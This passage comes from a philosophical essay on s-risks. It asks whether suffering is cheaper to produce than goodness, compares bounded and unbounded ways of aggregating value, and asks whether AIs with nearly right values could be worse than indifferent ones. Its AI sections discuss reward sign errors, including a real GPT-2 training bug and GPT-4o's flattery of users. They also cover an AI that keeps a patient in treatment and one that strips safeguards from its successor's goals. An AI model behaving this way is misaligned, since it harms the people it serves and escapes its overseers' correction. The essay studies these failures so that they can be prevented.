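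Pummer thinks these difficulties may push philosophers back towards simple theories, most likely hedonism, a shift he calls "the big crunch". Hedonism satisfies his constraint automatically. He considers similar constraints for other goods, for instance that there is a limit to how good a completely irrational life can be. He suspects these will be less convincing than the one about pain, but does not argue for this in detail.

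Premise 2 implies a constraint of this kind for every component. For example, it implies a limit on how good a world without friendship can be, however happy and knowledgeable its inhabitants are. Defenders of the conjunctive view therefore face Pummer's choice between hypersensitivity and limits for each component. They can avoid this by putting an upper limit on the value of the whole, but then they can't also say that the value of the best worlds is unlimited.

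His constraint about pain gives less support to premise 3 than one might expect, because it limits how good a life of pain can be without specifying the limit. That limit could be far above zero, so someone could accept the constraint and still think that a painful life full of friendship and discovery was well worth living.

### Whether pain can be enough when pleasure is not

Many people who would refuse the machine, and would not call a galaxy of hedonium a very good world, still think that a galaxy of agony would be a very bad one. These views are consistent, but some reasons for rejecting the machine make it hard to hold both. If feelings had no value without contact with reality, then agony in the tank would not matter either. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide" and described the person in the tank as "an indeterminate blob", yet few people would be indifferent if that person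 were in agony. Anyone who thinks that pain alone can make a world very bad needs a reason for rejecting the machine that applies to pleasure but not to pain.

On Moore's view, the worth of pleasure depends on what accompanies it far more than the badness of pain does. Someone who accepts this can say that the machine takes away what makes pleasure valuable but leaves pain just as bad. But the view rests on Moore's judgments about imagined cases, which hedonists do not share.

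The contrast between pleasure and pain may also be smaller than it looks, because people tend to judge them against different things. They find endless bliss in a machine lacking compared with a good life in reality, but they compare agony with nothing at all and find it worse. Many might still say that the bliss is better than dreamless sleep. Agony alone might also seem to fall short of the worst possible life, which could add betrayal, humiliation and the ruin of everything the person had worked for. A pluralist could then treat pleasure and pain alike. On a scale from −100 to +100, pleasure alone might get a world to +20 and pain alone to −20, with other goods and evils needed to reach the ends of the scale.

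To keep the asymmetry, defenders of the conjunctive view have to say that pain alone gets most of the way to the worst world, while pleasure alone gets only a small part of the way to the best. The claim about pain is plausible for torture. If Ruth learned that the man torturing her was an old friend, her situation would be worse, but hardly five times worse. The claim about pleasure is less clear. Only 5.3% approved of Inglis's blissful future, which suggests that people think bliss without a world is worth little. But 54.5% chose the machine for Boris because they thought a more enjoyable illusion was better for him than real life. People who agree with that majority can still value friendship and freedom for their own sake, but they accept that pleasure makes up for much of what the machine takes away.

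## How much good or bad the same resources can produce

People who refuse the experience machine want a real friend and real hills as well as a pleasant feeling, and providing these may take extra resources. Pain seems to need only a mind to feel it. Very bad worlds could therefore be easier to reach than very good ones, in the sense that they would take fewer resources to produce.

In the 2017 discussion of s-risks, one participant argued that what humans value should take far more resources to produce than pain, because pain depends only on internal states, while much of what humans value depends partly on external ones. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about philosophy, objected that the extra ingredients of a good world might be complex and yet need little mass or energy. He allowed that the best world might take more time or effort to achieve than the worst, but said it could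 still be about as good as the worst world is bad.

### What the extra ingredients cost

Suppose that a unit of suffering requires only a mind in pain, while a unit of good requires ten inputs: a mind in a pleasant state, plus nine others such as friendship, freedom and unfamiliar places. If each input takes 1 unit of resources, 100 units of resources can produce 100 units of suffering or 10 units of good. If the nine further inputs take only 0.01 each, a unit of good takes 1 + 9 × 0.01 = 1.09, and the same resources can produce about 92 units of good.

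The list of goods has ten items in both cases, so the difference comes from the total resources the extras need, not from how many there are. If eight of them needed 0.01 units of resources each and the ninth needed 50, a unit of good would take 51.08 units, nearly all of it for one item. The argument that good takes more resources to produce than bad could therefore be stronger for someone who values only pleasure and untouched wilderness than for someone with twenty values that each need few resources.

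External states do not always require many resources. Whether Ruth's friend is a real friend is an external matter, but it is the false friend who costs money, which her brother has to pay. A real friend is another mind, which presumably takes as much energy to run as Ruth's, but that mind enjoys the weekend too, so the only extra resources needed are those that let the two talk to each other. People can also share many external goods. If a landscape takes 1,000 units to maintain and a million people walk in it, it uses 0.001 units per person.

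Present energy use makes good lives look more resource-intensive, relative to bad ones, than they may need to be. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the world economy uses more than 2,000 watts per person, and a prisoner could suffer horribly on a small fraction of that. But most of this energy goes to buildings, vehicles, factories and the like, which digital minds could largely do without. The ratio of 100 to 1 reflects one way of supplying the goods people value, and other ways may use much less energy. People who insist on physical hills rather than simulated ones would still need the resources for them.

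Someone unsure how efficiently good and bad can be produced can average over the possibilities, but the result depends on which side is held fixed, as with Chi's argument from moral uncertainty. Another participant in the 2017 discussion put the chance that good can be produced as efficiently as bad at more than 25%. Suppose that a joule always yields one unit of suffering, and that it yields one unit of good with a probability of 25% and only a millionth of a unit otherwise. The expected yield of good is then just over 0.25, so a joule produces about four times as much suffering as good in expectation, even though there is a 75% chance that it produces a million times as much. If the yield of good is fixed at one unit instead, and the yield of suffering is one unit with a probability of 25% and a million units otherwise, the expected ratio is about 750,000. The first calculation suits the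 present argument better, because the argument is that complex goods take a lot of resources to produce, not that suffering takes surprisingly few.

### Long descriptions and high running costs

Chi finds it very plausible, on a first pass, that complex goods are much less energy-efficient than suffering. Chi's reason is that people commonly define complexity as computational complexity, which translates directly into energy use. Computational complexity is about how much work a computer must do to complete a task, and more work on the same hardware generally takes more energy.

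But people who call human values complex often mean algorithmic complexity, which is the length of a description. *Complexity of value* defines the idea by the amount of data an AI's preferences would have to contain for the AI to do the right things without further human advice. A program that counts to a trillion one step at a time fits on a single line but takes a trillion steps to run. A program that prints *Middlemarch* has to contain the whole novel, in compressed form at best, yet it finishes almost at once. So satisfying human values need not use much energy, even if a list of them would not fit on one page of code, as *Complexity of value* maintains. The test calebp proposed, which compares the lengths of programs for friendly and hostile robots, also measures description length and not the resources needed to run them.

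As with the design of hedonium, a civilisation also has to pay for a long description only once, however many people benefit.

A better argument for Chi's conclusion is that pain may need a much simpler mind than a good like friendship does. To enjoy a friendship, Ruth needs memory, language and some understanding of another person, all of which use energy. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and a human about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. If a mind the size of a fly's could suffer as badly as a human, suffering could take vastly fewer resources to produce than any good that needs a human-sized mind. This difference disappears if a fly's pain counts only in proportion to its neurons. Nobody knows how badly such small minds can suffer, or whether they can suffer at all. A hedonist could also reply that tiny minds would need just as few resources to produce pleasure, but this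 will not help people who see little value in filling a universe with happy insects.

Even within one kind of mind, the value of an experience need not be proportional to the energy it uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, as saying that one could give up ten years of life for the few seconds of bliss it brought him. If five such seconds were worth ten years, each would be worth about 63 million ordinary seconds, but his brain can't have used anywhere near 63 million times as much energy. They doubt that he would have made the trade. They also mention a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

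They infer that the value of different uses of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are far better than almost all the others. They also think the worst experiences are far worse than most. Comparing hedonium with dolorium therefore means comparing two extremes that a civilisation would be unlikely to reach without searching for them. Accidental suffering would probably be much less concentrated than dolorium, even if dolorium took fewer resources to produce than hedonium.

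### How tightly minds can be packed

In a comment on Chi's post, Lukas Gloor argued that evils combine more easily than goods. He also presumes there that worlds with genuine company "cannot be packed too tightly with sentient minds". A dystopia can be packed more tightly because it may be repetitive and solitary, so the same matter could hold more victims than happy people.

Minds packed closely together could have richer relationships than minds scattered between the stars, because their messages would take less time to arrive. The number of minds depends more on how much computing power each one's surroundings require than on their need for company.

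Suppose that running a mind takes 1 unit of resources and running a convincing fake character takes 0.2. A private simulation with one inhabitant and ten fake characters then takes 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3 units. If eleven people share a simulation instead, each has ten real companions, and the simulation takes 1 unit per person plus whatever the scenery and communication require. Under these assumptions, giving someone real companions takes fewer resources per person than giving them convincing fake ones.

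Agony needs neither, so a victim alone with a painful stimulus might take little more than 1 unit of computation, and Gloor seems right that dystopias can be packed at least as tightly as utopias. How much more tightly depends on how much computation scenery, freedom and variety require. Freedom requires options, but a simulation need only compute the ones people take, as a video game draws only the part of the map that the player can see. If Ruth turns left at the gate, the simulation doesn't have to compute the valley on the right, even though she could have gone there.

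A thousand different lives take longer to describe than a thousand copies of one life, but they take about as much energy to run, because each copy has to run too. An engineer could save energy by running the life once and using the result a thousand times, but then there would arguably be only one life. Repetition therefore makes a dystopia easier to design without much reducing the energy needed to run it.

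If the scenery, communication and options for each happy person need half as many resources as the person's mind, the same resources support 1.5 times as many victims as happy people. For the ratio to reach the thousands, the surroundings would have to need thousands of times as many resources as the mind. This could be true for people who want to live among physical mountains, but it is hard to see why it would be true for those who mainly want the other minds to be real. Gloor claims only that there is at least some kind of asymmetry.

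A ratio of this size is easy to offset if goods and bads can be added together. If a unit of good takes 1.5 times as many resources to produce as a unit of bad, the good outweighs the bad as long as it gets more than 1.5 times the resources that the bad does.

### Two ways of adding up a mixed world

The comparison so far has treated the billionth unit of good as worth as much as the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views linear and unbounded, meaning that value grows in proportion to the resources people use well and has no upper limit. The part of the universe that a civilisation from Earth could affect contains about 20 billion galaxies, or 10^22 stars. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible.

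Views on which value is linear in resources can seem fanatical. They imply that a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in the solar system. If the utopia achieves as much value per star as the best future, it is worth one part in 10^22 of the best future, while the gamble is worth one part in 100,000, or 10^17 times as much. Many people find this absurd, which is one reason to think that value is bounded, so that a future can approach a maximum but never exceed it.

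A bounded view also needs a way to handle worlds that contain both goods and bads. One method, separate aggregation, applies a bounded function to the total goods and to the total bads, then subtracts the second result from the first. The other, joint aggregation, subtracts the total bads from the total goods, then applies the function to the difference.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has ten units of good and one of bad with a future that has five units of good and none of bad. They don't choose a particular function, so let us use f(x) = 1 − e^(−x/3) purely as an illustration. It starts at 0 and rises towards 1, more and more slowly. The two futures then score as follows:

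Ten goods and one bad, separately: f(10) − f(1) = 0.96 − 0.28 = 0.68

Ten goods and one bad, jointly: f(10 − 1) = f(9) = 0.95

Five goods and no bads, on either method: f(5) = 0.81

The smaller future, which has no bads, is better under separate aggregation, while the larger one is better under joint aggregation. With joint aggregation, the larger future's single bad cancels its tenth good, which adds only about 0.01 because the curve is nearly flat at that point. Separate aggregation puts bads on their own curve, which is steepest at the first bad, so the same bad takes away 0.28.

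### When one bad star system is too many

The difference becomes extreme at large scales. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation that has settled all 10^22 stars and made everything good except for one part in 10^22, which is bad. As an invented example, suppose each star system can hold three units of good or three of bad. A common-sense utopia around one star then scores f(3) = 0.63, which counts as mostly great because it is more than half the maximum. The table gives rounded scores for this and other futures, with the linear scores scaled so that the best future gets 1.

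| Future | Linear | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every system good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One system good, the rest empty | 10^−22 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| One system bad, the rest good | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 60% of systems good, 40% bad | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal numbers, plus one extra good system | 10^−22 | 0.63 | 0 |

In the third row, the single bad system subtracts 0.63, and more goods cannot make up for this because their value has practically reached its limit of 1. With this function, no future with more than about 2.1 units of bad can be mostly great on separate aggregation, however much good it contains. One part in 10^22 of the world's wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

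The scores are lower still if goods have a limit and bads do not. Suppose every unit of bad subtracts a third, the rate at which f begins to rise. Three units of bad, or a single star system, then cancel any amount of good. The Center on Long-Term Risk's example of a future with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones would be strongly negative, though very good on a linear view and close to the maximum on joint aggregation. Premise 3 does not cover mixed worlds like this one, but nearly all of them are negative under separate aggregation without a lower bound.

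On this view, the same resources can also produce more bad than good for a reason unrelated to engineering. Even if hedonium and dolorium were equally efficient, the later joules spent on hedonium would add almost no value. This asymmetry does not require several components of value, because a hedonist could also put a limit on the value of pleasure but not on the badness of pain.

### Problems with both methods

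A bounded view has to specify what its limit applies to. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural choice is the value of the whole universe. But the universe may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, in which case humanity would contribute only a tiny part of its total value. Over such a small range a curve is almost a straight line, so a view with a universal limit would give nearly the same results as a linear view for anything humanity does.

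The results in the table require a low limit on the difference humanity makes. Awkwardly, a view that limits this difference can rank one option above another even when the other gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Raising the limit doesn't help much, because the view then becomes nearly linear again and common-sense utopia no longer counts as mostly great.

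The last row of the table illustrates another problem with joint aggregation, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale tipping. When good and bad systems are equal in number, the future is worth no more than extinction. Turning one empty system into a common-sense utopia raises the future's score to 0.63, although almost nothing about the universe has changed. The row above is at least as troubling, because four-tenths of all star systems are full of misery and the future still scores almost as well as one with no misery.

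They consider any meaningful lower bound implausible, whether goods and bads are aggregated separately or jointly. With f as the curve for bads, a world with 30 units of bad and no good scores −0.99995. Adding a trillion more units of bad can lower this by no more than 0.00005, while adding a hundredth of a unit of good raises it by about 0.003 on separate aggregation. Separate aggregation therefore implies that doing both is better than doing neither. Joint aggregation avoids that result, but it implies that the same world would be improved by a coin toss that adds a trillion units of bad on tails and 30 units of good on heads. Heads brings the world up to 0 and tails leaves it at about −1, so the expected score is about −0.5, compared with −0.99995 without the toss.

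For these reasons, Moorhouse and MacAskill regard separate aggregation without a lower bound as perhaps the least implausible bounded view. They argue that one could always make a dystopia twice as bad, by making it much bigger or its suffering worse. But a similar argument seems to apply to utopias, so anyone who accepts it for bads needs a reason to reject it for goods. The reason was supposed to be that unbounded goods lead to fanaticism, but unbounded bads lead to it too. If the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, a one-in-10,000 chance of the worst roughly cancels a near-certainty of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that bounded views with no lower limit, or a very low one, may favour extinction for this reason.

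### Uncertainty about whether value is bounded

Someone who is unsure which view is right has to weigh them against each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill take three views and give each a probability of one third. On all three, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1:

| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.0001 | −1 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.8 | −1 |
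| Bounded above only | 0.8 | −10,000 |

They then compare two options. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia (a near-best future) and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If eutopia is as good as the best feasible future and dystopia as bad as the worst, the safe option averages about 0.53 across the three views and the ambitious one about −333. The ambitious option's average is so low because it scores −999.3 on the view with no lower bound, compared with 0.6 on each of the others.

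But the calculation assumes that the best future is worth the same on every view. Suffering might instead be equally bad on the unbounded view and the view that is bounded only above, since neither limits how bad it can be. If the worst future is worth −10,000 on both, the best future is worth 10,000 on the unbounded view but 1 on the other two. The safe option then averages about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion about which option is better, because the two look almost equally attractive under another reasonable way of comparing the views, which equalises how much is at stake on each.

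## Whether nearly right values in an AI are worse than indifferent ones

Anyone who can fill whole galaxies with good or bad lives will probably use AI to do it, so the result will depend on what that AI values. According to the 2017 discussion of s-risks, most of the powerful AIs that people might build would end human life and do no further harm, one with correct values would do enormous good, and one with almost correct values might create something far worse than extinction.

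One participant pictured the possible AI designs as a landscape in which height represents value. Most of it is a flat plain of AIs that want something irrelevant, such as paperclips, and kill everyone while getting it. The correct designs form a narrow peak, surrounded by a pit of nearly correct designs that is much deeper than the peak is tall. If people who aim for the peak are more likely to end up in the pit, the participant would prefer an indifferent AI from the plain.

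If very bad outcomes are bad enough, certain extinction can be preferable to a project that is more likely to end very well than very badly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a very good outcome is worth +100, extinction 0 and a very bad outcome −500. Suppose also that a project has a 30% chance of the very good outcome, a 10% chance of the very bad one, and otherwise ends in extinction. Its expected value is 0.3 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = −20, which is worse than the value of 0 for certain extinction.

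### How a near miss could happen

An AI whose values are almost the intended ones could produce a worse outcome than an indifferent AI, because it might create an enormous population of miserable people. An indifferent AI has little reason to create minds, so its population would stay close to zero. An AI with most human values would try to fill the universe with people, and if it is wrong about how their lives should go, most of them could be miserable.

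Leaving out most components of human values would not have this effect. An AI whose values left out boredom might give everyone the same pleasant day forever. An AI that valued friendship and knowledge but didn't mind pain would still have some reason to limit pain, because people in agony can't have much of either. The worst cases require an AI that wants minds to exist and either cares little about how they feel or is badly mistaken about it.

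Sotala and Gloor use Nick Bostrom's term "flawed realization" for such an outcome. They warn that an AI learning its values from people might give too much weight to something that now seems pointless. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper sexual dreams, and they thought preventing the dreams was more important than relieving the pain. An AI with a similar priority could allow vast suffering for the sake of another value, or it could learn the human tendency to celebrate cruelty. Either could happen without a technical fault, since the AI might be copying values that people really held.

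DiGiovanni argues in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that most goals an AI could have are indifferent to suffering, so most failures to give it human values would not give it the goal of causing suffering. But training that almost succeeds makes suffering highly relevant to the AI's decisions, and one further error could then lead it to seek suffering instead of avoiding it.

If so, partial progress in giving AIs human values could make things worse. Suppose research raises the chance of reaching the peak from 10% to 20%, but also raises the chance of the pit from 1% to 4%. With the values above, the expected value falls from 10 − 5 = 5 to 20 − 20 = 0.

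### Two meanings of "nearly right"

An AI's values can be nearly right in two very different senses. They can rate outcomes almost correctly, or they can differ only slightly from the right values in how an engineer would write them down.

Suppose the AI's rating of every outcome is within *d* of that outcome's true value, and the AI can bring about whichever outcome it rates highest. It rates the best outcome at most *d* below its true value, and it rates the outcome it chooses at least as highly. The chosen outcome's true value is at most *d* below its rating, and so at most 2*d* below the true value of the best outcome. If the best future is worth +100 and the AI's ratings are never off by more than 5, it will choose a future worth at least +90.

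So an AI that is nearly right about the value of every outcome cannot choose a terrible future when a wonderful one is available. An AI that does choose the terrible future must be badly wrong about some outcomes, but a tiny change to its design can cause an error that large. If V is a correct measure of value, an AI that maximises −V differs from a correct one by a single minus sign, and it ranks the worst possible world highest.

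Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, argued in 2022 that small errors in an AI's values may do little harm. This is plausible for errors in how heavily the AI weights each value. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between friendship and knowledge, and the result's value is the sum of the square roots of the two shares. The best split is 50 each, worth 14.14. An AI that gives knowledge 10% too little weight spends about 55 on friendship and 45 on knowledge, and loses only 0.14% of the value. An AI that gives knowledge no weight spends everything on friendship and loses 29%. This is a much bigger error, even though the AI's list of values is missing only one item.

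### When an AI's goal leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled omissions like this mathematically. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. A robot gets a goal that includes only some of these attributes and pursues it as far as it can. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

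They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's goal ends up at its lowest level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise one that the goal includes.

Their main theorem is that, for any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually bring the person's utility down to that level or below if the lowest possible level of even one omitted attribute is low enough. This is true of every incomplete goal, as long as any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable. Roughly, this condition holds when each further unit of an attribute adds less and less value for the resources it uses. Without the condition, the result would not hold for some incomplete goals.

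For example, suppose there are three attributes and 3 units of resources. Raising an attribute by one level uses one unit, and lowering it by one level frees one. An attribute at level *x* contributes 1 − e^(−*x*) to the person's utility. This contribution is 0 at level 0, approaches 1 as the level rises, and drops increasingly fast as the level falls below 0. The best arrangement puts all three attributes at level 1, for a total utility of about 1.90. The table shows the total utility if the robot's goal omits one or two attributes.

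| Lowest possible level | One omitted | Two omitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.01 | −2.44 |
| −3 | −17.2 | −37.2 |

Leaving out an attribute can therefore lead to lost value or to disvalue, depending on whether the attribute can be negative. If Mathison is right that autonomy has no negative counterpart, a robot that ignored autonomy would produce a result like those in the top row. A robot that ignored pain could produce one like those in the bottom row.

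The model assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources, however low it already is. This is doubtful for suffering. Crowding hens into small cages saves a farmer money, but torturing them would take extra effort. An AI that ignored their welfare might therefore make them miserable without making them as miserable as possible.

The example also counts against the claim that near misses are especially bad, since omitting two attributes does more damage than omitting one, and omitting all three would presumably do the most. But the model leaves out the reason for expecting near misses to be worse, because it assumes that more of any attribute is always better. This isn't true of the number of lives, since adding lives makes a world better if they are happy but worse if they are miserable.

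### When an AI treats a means as an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers an AI whose goal includes everything people want but also gives some value, for its own sake, to a step toward getting it. The paper proves that in a simple setting, even a slight value of this kind can lead to the worst possible result.

Suppose Ruth has a chronic illness. Each ordinary day scores 0, and she has a one in 100 chance that day of getting a hospital appointment for the next. The treatment hurts, so that day scores −1, but she feels so well on the following day that it scores 100. Then she is back to ordinary days. If she accepts every appointment, she averages about 0.97 a day.

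An AI that manages her care notices that she always accepts, and concludes that a day of treatment is worth 5 in itself. It calculates that treating her and then letting her recover averages only about 1.03 a day, because appointments are so rare, while keeping her in treatment averages 5. So it never lets her leave, and she averages −1 a day, the worst possible average in this example. An AI that ignored her would have left her at home with an average of 0.

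Here, nearly right values are worse than indifference. The AI is wrong about one kind of day, by 6 points on a scale that runs to 100. That error is large compared with the average of 0.97 that Ruth could have had, so the result is consistent with the limit of 2*d*.

Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some unrewarding state on the way to them is easy to stay in. They also show that a common method of learning goals from people's choices makes this mistake if people choose partly based on what they expect to happen later. In one earlier experiment, an AI playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with learned rewards had to use a ladder to reach a key, but stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. However, the theorem covers only the three-state example, and nobody knows how often real environments have both kinds of state.

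### A sign error in training

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a small real case of an AI being trained toward the opposite of its intended goal. Researchers were training a language model to write text that human raters would like. A bug flipped the sign of the reward, so training favored the text that raters would score lowest. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced only that kind of text.

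Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, the textual equivalent of a universe of paperclips. But the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that affects how far the model strays from ordinary language, and the model still wrote fluently. OpenAI called the result "maximally bad output". The model could produce it because it combined this fluency with a good deal of learning about what the raters disliked.

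The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested that letting any rater stop the process could have prevented it. The incident shows that a sign error can last through a whole training run, but it doesn't show how likely such an error would be in a powerful AI, whose builders would have much more reason to check for it.

In a more recent case, a reward had the wrong weight rather than the wrong sign. In April 2025, OpenAI's model GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively. According to lecture slides by Lambert, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards in training. The new version did well on standard tests and users in trials preferred it, but expert testers said it "felt off". People do want an assistant to please them, so this goal was nearly right.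 The resulting assistant was worse, but far from the opposite of what people wanted.

### Keeping the design far from the worst ones

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposes that engineers keep an AI's design far from any design whose outcome would be worse than killing everyone quickly and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI with a complete and correct description of human values would break this rule. A sign error could make it seek the worst possible world, and anyone trying to extort something from it would know what to threaten.

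Engineers might try to protect such an AI with a decoy, by telling it that the worst thing in the world is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless number on it. After a sign error, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But Yudkowsky expects a clever AI to realise that the papers are a danger only because its own goals mention them, and so to leave them out of its successor's goals. A better decoy might be something harmless that would happen now and then anyway.

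He prefers not to give the first powerful AIs a full account of human values. They would instead carry out limited tasks and avoid effects their operators had not approved. Their training examples could give death and every fate worse than death the same label, "bad". An AI that could not tell these apart could not aim for the worse ones, even if a sign error reversed its goals. It also could not design the best possible future by itself, so this plan suits the first powerful AIs better than those that would eventually shape the universe.

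Although his work on fragile values is the main source for the conjunctive view, Yudkowsky thinks that outcomes worse than extinction are "a much smaller target" than extinction itself. He argues that most simple goals would lead an AI to kill everyone, while lasting torment requires a goal that specifically picks out very bad outcomes. A calculator that gives 34 as the sum of 17 and 17 is very close in design to one that gives −34, but nobody worries about this because engineers can prevent the error. He still wants an AI's design to be further than that from the worst designs, which are so bad that even a tiny chance of them matters.

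### Suffering under an indifferent AI

An AI can cause suffering without having it as a goal, so indifferent values may also lead to outcomes that are worse than nothing. Worker robots and simulations could suffer as a by-product, and Sotala and Gloor give a reason to think that happiness might not offset this. They cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and relationships. An AI whose goals required obedient workers with fixed duties might therefore have much more use for fear than for joy.

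The scale of this suffering depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of model of oneself, as some researchers think, few of these workers may be able to suffer. Some suffering might also occur at the peak. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. A utilitarian AI that accepted this figure might use suffering robots if they could start the work sooner.

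Indifferent AIs could cause more suffering in expectation than near misses, even if each near miss is much worse, because indifferent AIs could be much more common. Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 failures are indifferent AIs that cause 1 unit of suffering each, and the other 10 are near misses that cause 50 units each. The indifferent AIs would cause 990 units in total, compared with 500 from the near misses.

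### Guarding against one simple evil

If the worst outcomes all involve immense suffering, engineers might prevent them by guarding against suffering alone. DiGiovanni suggests this may be easier than securing a utopia. Suppose human values have ten components, and engineers have an independent 90% chance of specifying each one correctly. They would have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of getting all ten right, but a 90% chance of getting suffering right.

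This guard would not secure a good future, since an AI can prevent all suffering by leaving nobody alive. Sotala and Gloor therefore treat it as a backup. They suggest a simpler, less ambitious fallback goal that would take over if the main goal failed certain safety checks. One possible fallback is to give people more time to work out the rest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a safeguard that works even if the robot's goal does not mention suffering. In their model, if the robot leaves every attribute its goal omits exactly as it was, any progress towards the goal is a real improvement. If the person can also keep changing which attributes the goal mentions, and some further conditions hold, the person and the robot eventually reach the best state available. But it is hard to make a robot leave unlisted things alone, and the person must always be able to change its goal.

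A guard that does mention suffering could also backfire, because the AI must know what suffering is to avoid it, and a sign error could then make the AI seek it. Sotala and Gloor add that if the fallback goal is to reduce suffering, rival AIs could create suffering to force concessions. An AI that knows nothing about suffering is safer from sign errors and extortion, but it could fill its factories with suffering workers without recognizing that they suffer. Engineers should therefore want the AI to understand suffering if they think most of the danger comes from such by-products, but they have reason to keep it ignorant if they worry more about sign errors and threats.
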